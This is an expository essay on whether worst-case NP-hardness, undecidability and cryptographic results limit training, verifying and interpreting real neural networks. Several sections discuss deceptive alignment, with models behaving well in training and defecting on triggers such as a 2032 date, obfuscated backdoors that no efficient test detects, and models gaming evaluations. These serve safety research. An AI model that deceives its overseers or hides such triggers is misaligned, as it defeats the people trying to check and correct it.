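# Do worst-case complexity and cryptographic results apply to ordinary trained neural networks?

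## What hardness theorems claim and what is in dispute

Computational complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs. Many of its best-known results show that, if some widely believed conjecture holds, no fast algorithm solves every case of a certain problem. Since the late 1980s, theorists have proved such results about training neural networks and about inspecting networks that already exist. A newer group of theorems concerns networks that an attacker has secretly altered. Engineers routinely train networks successfully, so researchers disagree about how far the theorems limit what anyone can do with the networks that engineers actually build. The disagreement matters most in AI safety, where people want to know how a model will behave before they rely on it.

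### Networks, problems and reductions

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by a table of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear operation to every sum. A small two-layer network computes

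f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights and σ might be the operation that replaces every negative number with zero. Fixing the weights fixes the function. A person who can read all the weights has white-box access to the network, while a person who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs has black-box access.

To train a network, a developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples or how little reward it earns. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights of a trained network therefore come from data or rewards rather than being written by hand. In hardness proofs, a mathematician usually picks the weights, or describes a recipe for them, so that the proof works.

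Complexity theorists distinguish a problem from its instances. "Does a network output 1 on at least one input?" is a problem, and each network is an instance of it. An algorithm solves the problem if it answers correctly on every instance, and it runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size, such as its square or cube. Trying every input does not run in polynomial time, because the number of possible inputs doubles with each yes-or-no variable added, reaching 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, at 100 variables. Theorists use "efficient" to mean polynomial time, which matches practical speed only loosely.

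Under these definitions, hardness theorems describe families of networks, never a single network. For any one fixed network, the answer to the question above is either yes or no, so a program that prints the correct answer exists, even if nobody knows which program that is.

Theorists usually prove hardness by reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another which shows that the second is at least as hard as the first. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024), a paper about why individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, gives an example based on the discrete logarithm problem. Given a prime number p and a base g, it is quick to raise g to the power x and find the remainder after division by p, even for numbers with hundreds of digits. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover x from that remainder, and nobody knows an efficient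 way to do it on an ordinary computer. With p = 23 and g = 5, the exponent 6 gives 15,625, which leaves the remainder 8. Recovering the 6 from the 8 takes a little trial and error, but the same task is infeasible with known methods when p is very large.

Suppose a network computes this function, and a researcher has an efficient tool that recovers the network's input from its last-layer activity. Anyone could then find a discrete logarithm by giving the tool the remainder, as though it were last-layer activity, and reading off x. So the tool would also be an efficient algorithm for discrete logarithms. This argument applies to any network that computes the function, whether or not gradient descent would ever find that network.

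The class NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Whether some input makes a network output 1 is such a problem, since the evidence is the input itself and checking it takes one run of the network. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. An efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore settle thousands of problems that have stayed open for decades, according to O'Reilly's *The hard thing about deep learning*. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

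Some of the earliest hardness results for neural networks concerned training. According to O'Reilly's account, J. Stephen Judd showed in 1988 that it is NP-hard to decide, given a network's layout and a set of training examples, whether any weights make the network correct on all the examples. The problem stays NP-hard when the network has to be correct on only two-thirds of them. Blum and Rivest later showed that it is NP-hard even for a network with two layers and three nodes.

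### What "worst case" ranges over

A worst-case claim covers everything in some range, and writers on this topic use three different ranges.

- **All networks.** No efficient algorithm decides, for every network, whether some input makes it output 1. Scott Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of a talk that he gave in October 2025, uses this question as his example of one that is provably NP-hard.
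- **All inputs to one network.** A model could behave normally on every input until it detects that the year is 2032. Jacob Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives this example. He works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do.
- **All strategies of an adversary.** A supplier who alters a model before delivery may use any efficient method to conceal the change. Cryptographers work to this standard by habit, and the Strachey Lecture *Privacy, Verification, Robustness* (2025) proposes their tools for machine learning platforms that worst-case adversaries with bounded computing power control.

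Arguments about AI often combine these ranges without distinguishing them. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that formally certifying an AI system's alignment over open-ended inputs is impossible under standard assumptions, partly because it is NP-hard to decide whether a feedforward network (one in which signals pass once from input to output) has a non-trivial alignment property over its full input domain. The property covers all inputs to one network, but the NP-hardness result is about deciding the property across all networks. Assuming P ≠ NP, no single efficient procedure gives the right answer for every network, but a developer might still obtain a certificate for a particular model if its structure allows a short proof.

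### How NP-hardness differs from cryptographic hardness

NP-hardness is a form of worst-case hardness, which means that no efficient algorithm is right on every instance of the problem. A few rare instances are enough to make a problem hard in this sense, so an algorithm could still be right on nearly every instance that people give it. Average-case hardness means that no efficient algorithm does well on instances drawn from a stated probability distribution. It implies worst-case hardness, as *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (2022) notes, but nobody has shown that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness in general.

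Cryptographers need the stronger condition because a cipher is useless if an attacker can break it for most keys, even if a few keys are secure. They therefore generate keys from a chosen distribution and rely on a cryptographic assumption, an unproved but heavily tested claim that a particular problem is hard on randomly generated instances. For discrete logarithms, the claim holds only for well-chosen primes, so the choice of distribution is part of the assumption.

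Theorists have applied such assumptions to neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a result about halfspaces. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a single neuron that switches on above a threshold computes one. The overlap of several halfspaces corresponds to a special type of two-layer network. The result assumes that it is hard to approximate the shortest vectors of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Under that assumption, no efficient learner can handle every function of this type, even if it may output any efficient predictor instead of a network of the same form. This makes the result stronger than Judd's, which concerns finding weights for a prescribed layout. The paper concludes that, without assumptions about the data, classes of threshold networks can encode cryptographically hard prediction problems,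 but that this does not imply that practical networks are impossible to learn.

Judd's NP-hardness result does not show how common the hard training sets are, so a sceptic can reply that they may never arise in practice. That reply fails against a cryptographic result, because almost every instance from the chosen distribution is hard. The sceptic must argue instead that the distribution is unrealistic, because real data and real training do not generate networks or learning tasks the way a cryptographer generates keys.

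How convincing this is depends on who produces the network. There is no evident reason why ordinary training would sample from a cryptographer's distribution. Someone tampering with a model can deliberately sample from one, which is why theorems about undetectable backdoors (hidden changes that no efficient test can find) rest on cryptographic assumptions.

### The objection and the reply

The objection is that training never produces the hard cases. Gradient descent starts from random weights, follows highly regular data, and reaches only a small part of the space of possible networks, while the hard instances lie elsewhere. The best evidence for this objection is that gradient descent has kept working in practice despite a proof that its general problem is hard. In 2021 Paul Goldberg of the University of Oxford and his co-authors proved that gradient descent, viewed as a general procedure,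 tackles a fundamentally difficult computational problem. Goldberg told Quanta Magazine (2021) that it has "a kind of worst-case hardness".

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) write in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that the success of deep learning makes such worst-case results "clearly unrealistic". Their example is parity, the function that indicates whether an odd number of some chosen bits are 1. A neural network can express it perfectly, but gradient descent cannot learn it efficiently when the chosen bits are unknown. They do not discard the theorem, though. Because it is true, any explanation of why training works that would apply equally to every target function must be wrong. A correct explanation has to identify a property that practical tasks have and parity lacks.

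The record of successful training supports the objection much better for learning than for inspection. Gradient descent's success at finding good weights shows that the learning problems people care about are mostly tractable, but it is no evidence that the resulting weights are easy to analyse. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano writes that he could generate random mathematics problems and observe that the language model GPT-5.6 solves them at a high rate, but could not predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Nobody has a record of successful inspection, comparable to the one for training, to set against the hardness theorems.

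Aaronson takes a position between the camps. He expects that in the worst case some information about a network's behaviour could be cryptographically obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that no efficient method extracts it from the weights. For him, the open question worth working on is "what can you learn from those weights in polynomial time" beyond what black-box queries would reveal. He says this matters for safety because any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and harmless, and people need to know whether it will act accordingly on prompts unlike any in its training.

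The case that worries him is called deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to act otherwise later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* traces the term to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. ARC describes a model that reasons internally about the objective developers are training it on and performs well on that objective unless it finds clues that it has left the training environment. ARC calls an input with such clues a defection trigger. Hilton's model that changes its behaviour in 2032 is an example. A deceptively aligned model behaves almost the same as an honest one on training inputs but very differently on the triggers. A model with a planted backdoor differs from a clean one in the same way. The main difference is that deceptive alignment arises from ordinary training, without an attacker.

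The reply to the objection rests on this possibility. A model that is deceptively aligned, or that someone has tampered with, would also behave well on typical inputs, so a method that works on most networks might fail on the one network where people need it. Christiano argues that gradient descent could even reinforce a drift towards wanting wide deployment instead of correcting it, because AI systems already recognise evaluations and one with that goal would do whatever made it look aligned. He does not present this as certain, and guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Mike Winer of ARC writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that gradient descent has shaped a model's weights "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us", so samples of the model's behaviour deserve less trust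 than samples from nature.

In its essay on backdoors, ARC acknowledges a gap in this reply. Its worst-case result relies on a cryptographic function that someone alters at one point and then obfuscates, and ARC concedes that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. ARC argues that a trained network could still be "punctured and obfuscated" in a looser sense, since most trained networks are largely opaque to the people who study them. But opacity to today's researchers is much weaker than opacity to every efficient algorithm, and no theorem shows that the first implies the second. The underlying difficulty, according to ARC, is that if training is treated as an adversary, an unconstrained adversary always wins, while any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

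Some people defend worst-case standards without relying on deceptive alignment, and Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, warns that people often conflate the different reasons for worst-case thinking. Defenders of these standards also see value in solutions that fall short of them. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists the benefits of partial success, which include algorithms that find explanations in practice even if they fail in the worst case.

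### What would count as a theorem about trained networks

A theorem applies to trained networks if it rules out a method on the networks people actually have. Proving such a theorem would require a mathematical description of which networks training tends to produce, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows how far we are from having one. The paper refutes several claims about feature visualization, a technique that generates images to reveal what a neuron responds to, by constructing networks for which the claims fail. It then considers how likely stochastic gradient descent (the usual training method, which estimates each step from a small random batch of data) is to produce such networks. The counterexamples are simple functions, so they can't be dismissed as something training would never learn. But estimating how often they occur would require a detailed understanding of the distribution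 of models that realistic training produces, which would resolve some very large open problems in learning theory.

A theorem can also be relevant by showing which extra assumption a method needs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a small example from image recognition, in which researchers explained how one curve-detecting neuron feeds another. To turn the explanation into a formal guarantee, they would have to prove that no third neuron cancels the signal. In practice, people assume that no such neuron exists unless someone has pointed one out. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary trained network but poor for one designed to mislead them, so the guarantee depends on where the network came from.

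The same reasoning has changed at least one research programme, ARC's. Most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two equal-sized programs that compute the same function. If a network's weights could be obfuscated this strongly, Winer writes, standard analysis of the finished weights would be "hopeless in the worst case". ARC therefore seeks extra information by watching the training process and recording structure as it enters the weights. ARC's own backdoor construction also suggests that extra information helps, because a defender who held the attacker's secret key could easily tell the altered function from the original.

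It is an open question how much of the training record such a defender would need. Aaronson describes a version of this question from Eric Neyman of ARC: whether a short digest of the training process, about as long as the description of the trained model, would always work as well as the complete record. Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample based on the RSA encryption function, in which the useful digest exists but computing it seems to require factoring a large number.

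## NP-hardness and undecidability of checking a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) posed the problem that most later verification tools try to solve. Given a network and a set of linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs, the problem is to decide whether any input that meets the input conditions produces an output that meets the output conditions. For example, the input conditions might keep every pixel of a photograph of a stop sign within 1/255 of its original value, and the output conditions might state that "speed limit" scores higher than "stop". If no permitted input produces such an output, no change of that size can fool the network in that way.

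Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) for networks that use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three items with "or". Each item is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values for the variables makes every clause true.

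Take a formula with two clauses:

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃)

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not x₂" becomes 1 − x₂. A single ReLU can then compute whether each clause is true:

c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

c₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − x₃)

The expression inside each ReLU is 1 minus the number of true items. If no item is true, it equals 1 and the clause scores 0. If at least one item is true, it is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause scores 1. The ReLU stops a clause with two or three true items from scoring more than 1 and making up for a false clause. A final neuron adds the scores, y = c₁ + c₂.

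| x₁, x₂, x₃ | c₁ | c₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The output y equals 2 exactly when both clauses are true, so a tool that could decide whether y ever equals 2 would also decide whether the formula has a solution. The same construction works for a thousand clauses, and writing down the network takes very little time.

So far the construction assumes that every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts fractions. If every input is ½, then every item equals ½, negated or not, so the three items in any clause add up to 1.5 and the clause scores 1. The network therefore reaches its maximum on every 3-SAT formula, even one with no solution. For example, the eight clauses made by placing negations on x₁, x₂ and x₃ in every possible way have no solution together, because every true-or-false assignment breaks exactly one of them.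 The output never exceeds 7 when the inputs are 0 or 1, but it is 8 at (½, ½, ½).

The network therefore needs extra neurons that rule out fractions. Katz and colleagues added ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input x, where ε is a very small number, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to admit only values within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that it doesn't: an input of 2ε gives 0, which passes, and in fact every input between 0 and 1 passes. They replaced it with

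bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. At x = ½ it equals −½. The repaired property requires bool(x) = 0 for every input and y equal to the number of clauses, and the reduction then works.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem belongs to NP. The original proof used the offending input as the evidence for a "yes" answer, without showing that some such input has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list that records whether each ReLU is on (its input is positive) or off. Fixing the list makes the network linear, so linear programming can find an offending input that matches the list, if one exists, in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing among the 2ⁿ possible lists for n ReLUs, so checking takes polynomial time for any class of networks in which the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

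### Whether training produces anything similar

In a network built by this reduction, each clause neuron has weights of 1 or −1 on three inputs and 0 on all the others, so anyone with white-box access could read the formula off the weights. There is no evident reason why gradient descent would produce such weights when training a network to classify photographs, although no theorem rules it out.

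To address the objection that their networks are unusual, Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and separately for networks whose weights take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive. They conclude that practical applications easily meet the requirements for NP-hardness. Restricting the shape or weight values in these ways therefore does not remove the hard cases. But the proof depends on weights that encode a formula, so it does not show that a trained network of the same shape is a hard case.

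A trained network could also be hard to check because of its inputs. Suppose a language model can reliably evaluate a logical formula in its prompt for given values of the variables. If a prompt contains a formula but not the values, then deciding whether any ending makes the model answer "true" is a 3-SAT problem, even though the weights came from ordinary training. The NP-hardness theorem does not strictly apply to one fixed model, because the model can read only prompts of limited length and will make some mistakes. The example does suggest that a capable model has some properties that are hard to check, but it doesn't show whether the properties that matter for safety are among them.

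### What verification tools can do

Katz and colleagues built a verification tool, Reluplex, even though the problem is NP-hard. They warned that its worst-case performance would be poor but said that its performance in practice could be quite reasonable. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programming. It lets ReLUs temporarily take wrong values, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when repairs keep failing. They tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns, but Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLUs. It proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

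Newer tools avoid most of the splitting by calculating bounds on each neuron's input. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the neuron ReLU(x − 0.2) is always on, so the tool can treat it as linear. The neuron ReLU(x − 0.5) is unstable, meaning it might be on or off. The tool approximates an unstable neuron and splits it into cases only if the approximation is too loose to settle the question.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven such tools performed on equally priced cloud computers. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on seven of the 25 benchmarks. "Proved" means the tool showed that the property holds, and "refuted" means it found an input that breaks the property.

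| Benchmark | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| 3-SAT networks | up to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Seven-layer image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifiers | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
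| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The 3-SAT benchmark uses the reduction described above. Its designer generated random formulas with up to 100 variables and wrote the network weights from them, so that the organisers would know the right answers in advance. Three tools solved all 100 instances, but α,β-CROWN failed on 75 of 200 questions about vision transformers trained by gradient descent. In this competition, networks built using the hardness proof were easier to check than some trained ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows on the worst formulas as their size increases. Formulas with 100 variables are small for modern solvers.

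The results on 3-SAT networks also show that proving no bad input exists is much harder than finding one. PyRAT, the tool that came third, found a solution for all 50 formulas that had one, but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

A timeout on a larger network shows that one tool did not finish within its limit, which was 100 seconds for the transformers and for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers. It is not evidence that the trained network contains NP-hard structure, because the tool's bounds may have been too loose. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled every question about a network with 138 million weights, where the permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole image. The ACAS Xu questions originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all 186 of them with a limit of about two minutes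 per question. The networks had not changed, so the earlier failures were due to the tools.

Someone can deliberately make a network harder to check. The Relusplitter benchmark does this by rewriting a network so that neurons that were always on or always off become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the instances. Because rewriting preserves the function, the difficulty must come partly from how the weights express it. A supplier could use this to frustrate inspection, but slowing down a tool gives much weaker protection than a cryptographic proof that no efficient test succeeds.

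Training can make a network easier to check. Interval bound propagation passes a range of inputs through the network during training, calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, and adds a penalty to the loss when the resulting output range allows a wrong answer. Gradient descent then favours weights for which these simple bounds are tight. The seven-layer classifiers in the table were trained with ordinary training, interval bound propagation or a related set-based method, but the published totals combine all three, so they do not show how much each method helps.

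The CIFAR-100 results understate the benefit of such training for a different reason. The developers trained those networks using CROWN, a simple bounding method, and the benchmark's designers then removed every image that plain CROWN could already verify. α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the remaining images.

Some architectures are designed to be easy to verify. Two-level lattice networks, for example, combine many linear functions in a fixed arrangement and have their own fast verification algorithms. Five general-purpose tools also solved all 32 competition instances of this type, although those networks had only two inputs.

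Tools sometimes report instances as solved when their answers are wrong. A tool called NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, many more than the winner. When the organisers allowed a rounding error of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 of those proofs turned out to be wrong. NNV's developers say that one of its methods, used for larger networks, gives only probabilistic guarantees. In another benchmark, the designers hid a counterexample in each of 50 instances, in places that standard attacks struggle to find. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of these instances as safe, and a tool called CORA reported 18. The winner found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the benchmark.

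The properties being checked are modest. Most of the image benchmarks test whether a small change to one picture alters its classification. The only language benchmark checks a classifier with about 4,000 weights that takes numerical summaries of sentences as input, not the language model that produces those summaries. None of the benchmarks tests anything close to whether a model is honest.

### Explanations and circuits

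Verification asks whether a network can misbehave. Interpretability research asks why it behaves as it does, and theorists have proved similar hardness results about that. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, such as a system that accepts or rejects a paper submitted to a journal. They considered several questions that an author might ask about a rejection:

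- **Minimum change.** Could changing at most k features of the paper reverse the decision?
- **Sufficient reason.** Is there a set of at most k features that guarantees rejection whatever the remaining features are?
- **Counting.** If some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance?

They compared three kinds of model. A free binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which no question appears twice on the same path, and decision trees are a special case. A perceptron is a single neuron with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is an ordinary ReLU network.

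| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check, such as one way of filling in the features that overturns the proposed reason. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer checking the evidence could solve any NP problem instantly. #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP problems. Theorists believe that both Σ₂ᵖ and #P contain problems harder than any in NP.

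Barceló and colleagues present these results as support for the common belief that simple models are easier to interpret. They do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to what people find understandable. They describe their multilayer networks as already trained, but this only means that the weights are fixed. The class includes every network with rational weights, whether or not training produced them, so these are worst-case results in the same sense as the verification result.

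Many practical versions of these questions are easier. If the paper has 100 features and the author asks about changing at most two of them, trying every possibility takes 5,050 runs of the model. The minimum-change problem becomes hard only when k, the number of changes allowed, can grow with the number of features. Counting the accepted papers exactly is #P-complete even for a single neuron, which is generally considered easy to understand, but a few thousand random samples would estimate the share of accepted papers to within a few percentage points. Sampling fails when the share is tiny, as it would be for a model that misbehaves only on rare triggers.

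The same distinction applies to circuit discovery, which looks for a small part of a network that reproduces some behaviour on its own. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on automating this search with provable guarantees, cites a complexity analysis of the task that Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham published in 2025. The reduction from 3-SAT shows why checking a circuit on all inputs is hard. If a network outputs 1 when its input solves a formula and 0 otherwise, then the empty circuit, which always outputs 0, matches the network on every input exactly when the formula has no solution. Checking the circuit is therefore as hard as showing that a 3-SAT formula has no solution.

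Researchers usually test a circuit on a chosen set of examples instead. This is quick, taking one run of the network and one of the circuit per example. Finding the smallest circuit that passes can still require a long search, since the number of possible circuits doubles with each candidate component. But understanding a model may not require the smallest circuit, so the hardness of that search doesn't prove that useful circuits are too hard to find. The bigger concern is that a circuit that matches the network on every test example may not match it on a backdoor trigger missing from those examples.

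### Arguments from undecidability

Some authors make the stronger claim that checking an AI system is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it, however long it runs. They usually rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has a given property. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

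The proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a method could decide whether any program is "well behaved", where some program Q is well behaved and a program that never outputs anything is not. Given any program M and input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w and then, if M stops, does whatever Q does. The new program is well behaved exactly when M stops on w, so the method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If a program that never outputs anything counts as well behaved, the same argument works with a Q that is not well behaved.

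According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem to the question of whether a program will take a harmful action. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends that instructors use Rice's theorem to examine claims about AI, including claims to verify "aligned" behaviour, because such guarantees "can never be total".

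This argument fails for a single neural network, because Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, which may run forever and use unlimited memory. A feedforward network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and a computer represents its inputs with finite precision. A CIFAR-100 image consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. A program could eventually answer any question about the network's behaviour by trying them all, so these questions are decidable, although the computation is infeasible. Checking a ReLU network is decidable even if the inputs are arbitrary real numbers, since a program can go through the on-off patterns of the network's units and solve a linear program for each. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* notes that exact evaluation is possible for restricted architectures with inputs of fixed length.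 The practical obstacle is the amount of computation, so the relevant theorems are those about NP-hardness.

An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is closer to an arbitrary program. With unlimited time and memory, it could run any computation before acting, and Rice's theorem would apply. The question becomes decidable again if a developer asks only whether the agent will do something harmful in its next million steps on a computer with limited memory.

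The theorem also leaves open whether particular programs can be checked, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) acknowledges. Programmers regularly prove things about their own programs. Someone who needs a safe program can write one along with a proof that it is safe, and a simple checker can be set to accept only programs that come with valid proofs. The checker will refuse some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* treats this as a limit on anyone who screens AI agents, but it matters little to a designer if some provably safe program does the job.

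The problem with this reply is that gradient descent, not a programmer, produces the program. Training yields millions or billions of weights and no proof. A programmer who gets stuck on a proof can restructure the code to make the proof easier, but the developer of a trained network has to find a proof for a program that wasn't designed to have one. A rule against using unproved programs might exclude every network capable of the task.

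Developers can regain some of that control by using verification during training. One VNN-COMP benchmark contains a small network that steers a simulated quadrotor aircraft. Its developers trained the controller together with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that serves as evidence of stability if it keeps falling as the aircraft settles. Of the 80 properties in the benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 68 and refuted 12. The approach works here because engineers can write stability as a set of inequalities and because the network has only 275 weights. Nobody has written comparable inequalities for honesty in a language model, so developers do not yet have a formal property to prove while training one.

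## Average-case complexity

A proof that verification is NP-hard does not show how often networks that are hard to verify occur. To study such questions, theorists attach a probability distribution to a problem's instances and call the pair a distributional problem. For example, deciding whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution becomes a distributional problem once someone specifies how to generate the formulas, such as by picking 430 clauses at random from all the possible clauses on 100 variables.

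Average-case hardness depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. Random formulas with only 200 clauses on 100 variables are easy because nearly all have many solutions. For the same number of variables, known solvers are slowest at around 430 clauses. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) report in their survey *Average-Case Complexity* that researchers believe random formulas are hard at certain numbers of clauses, but that no theorem supports this belief.

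### What it means to solve a problem on average

Leonid Levin founded the theory in 1986 with a definition that looks odd at first, but simpler definitions have flaws. Polynomial expected running time, the obvious criterion, can hold on one machine and fail on another that is only polynomially slower. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the slow one adds only one step to the average. On a simpler machine that squares every running time, the slow input takes 4ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average, which is now exponential. The median, by contrast, can ignore slow inputs entirely. An algorithm that is fast on 70% of inputs and extremely slow on the other 30% still has a low median.

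Levin's definition requires that the longer an algorithm takes on some inputs, the rarer those inputs must be. In one formulation, the probability that the algorithm takes more than t steps on a random input of size n must be at most p(n)/t^ε, for some polynomial p and some ε > 0. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) explains the idea as a contest between a person who poses problems and a person who solves them. If the poser searches at random for an instance that takes T steps to solve, the search takes at least some fixed power of T steps, so the poser's advantage is at most polynomial.

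An equivalent definition lets the algorithm answer "don't know" on some instances. For any failure rate δ, it must do so on at most a fraction δ of instances, be correct on all the others, and run in time polynomial in n/δ. Theorists call such an algorithm an errorless heuristic. A weaker definition lets the algorithm give wrong answers on a fraction δ of instances without warning. An errorless method for inspecting neural networks would flag a network that it could not analyse, while the weaker kind could report the same network as safe.

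Both definitions depend on the distribution, and some distributions don't separate average-case from worst-case difficulty. Levin showed that under one peculiar distribution, solving a problem on average is as hard as solving it in the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a later proof by Li and Vitányi, which uses a distribution that makes a string more probable the shorter its shortest description is. If an algorithm fails on some input of length n, then "the first input of length n on which this algorithm fails" is a short description of such an input. That input therefore has a fairly high probability, and the algorithm fails too often to count as good on average.

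Theorists usually study only samplable distributions, which a polynomial-time program can generate. Bogdanov and Trevisan remark that any distribution occurring in nature is arguably samplable. The distribution of trained networks is also samplable if an efficient process could have generated the training data, since training is a program that turns random numbers and data into weights.

Levin, and later Impagliazzo and Levin, found problems that are complete for average-case complexity, as 3-SAT is for NP. One of them asks whether a given nondeterministic program can accept a given input within a given number of steps. If that problem is easy on uniformly random instances, then every problem in NP is easy on average for every samplable distribution.

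### Five possible worlds

Nobody knows whether NP problems are hard on average, even assuming P ≠ NP. Impagliazzo describes five worlds that are consistent with what theorists have proved.

| World | Hard NP instances exist | Someone can generate them efficiently | Someone can generate them along with their solutions | Strangers can agree on a secret in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | no | no | no | no |
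| Heuristica | yes | no | no | no |
| Pessiland | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minicrypt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The sceptic's view of hardness theorems is closest to Heuristica, Impagliazzo's hypothetical world where P ≠ NP but typical instances of NP problems are easy. Impagliazzo illustrates it with a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss. The teacher might need a week to find a problem that Gauss could not solve in a day, and a year to find one he could not solve in a month.

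Impagliazzo then gives a reason why this world might be less comfortable than it sounds. A chip designer wants the smallest circuit that computes some function, and so needs a way to check whether a candidate circuit is correct. A good average-case algorithm works on most circuits, but minimal circuits seem to take exponential time to find, so they could be the rare instances on which the algorithm fails.

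Like minimal circuits, trained networks result from a long search for something good, but training finishes in a feasible amount of time. Heuristica is a hypothetical world where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. If we lived there, any NP question about trained networks would be easy for most of the networks that a given training process produces, with rare exceptions. The time allowed would grow with the length of the training run.

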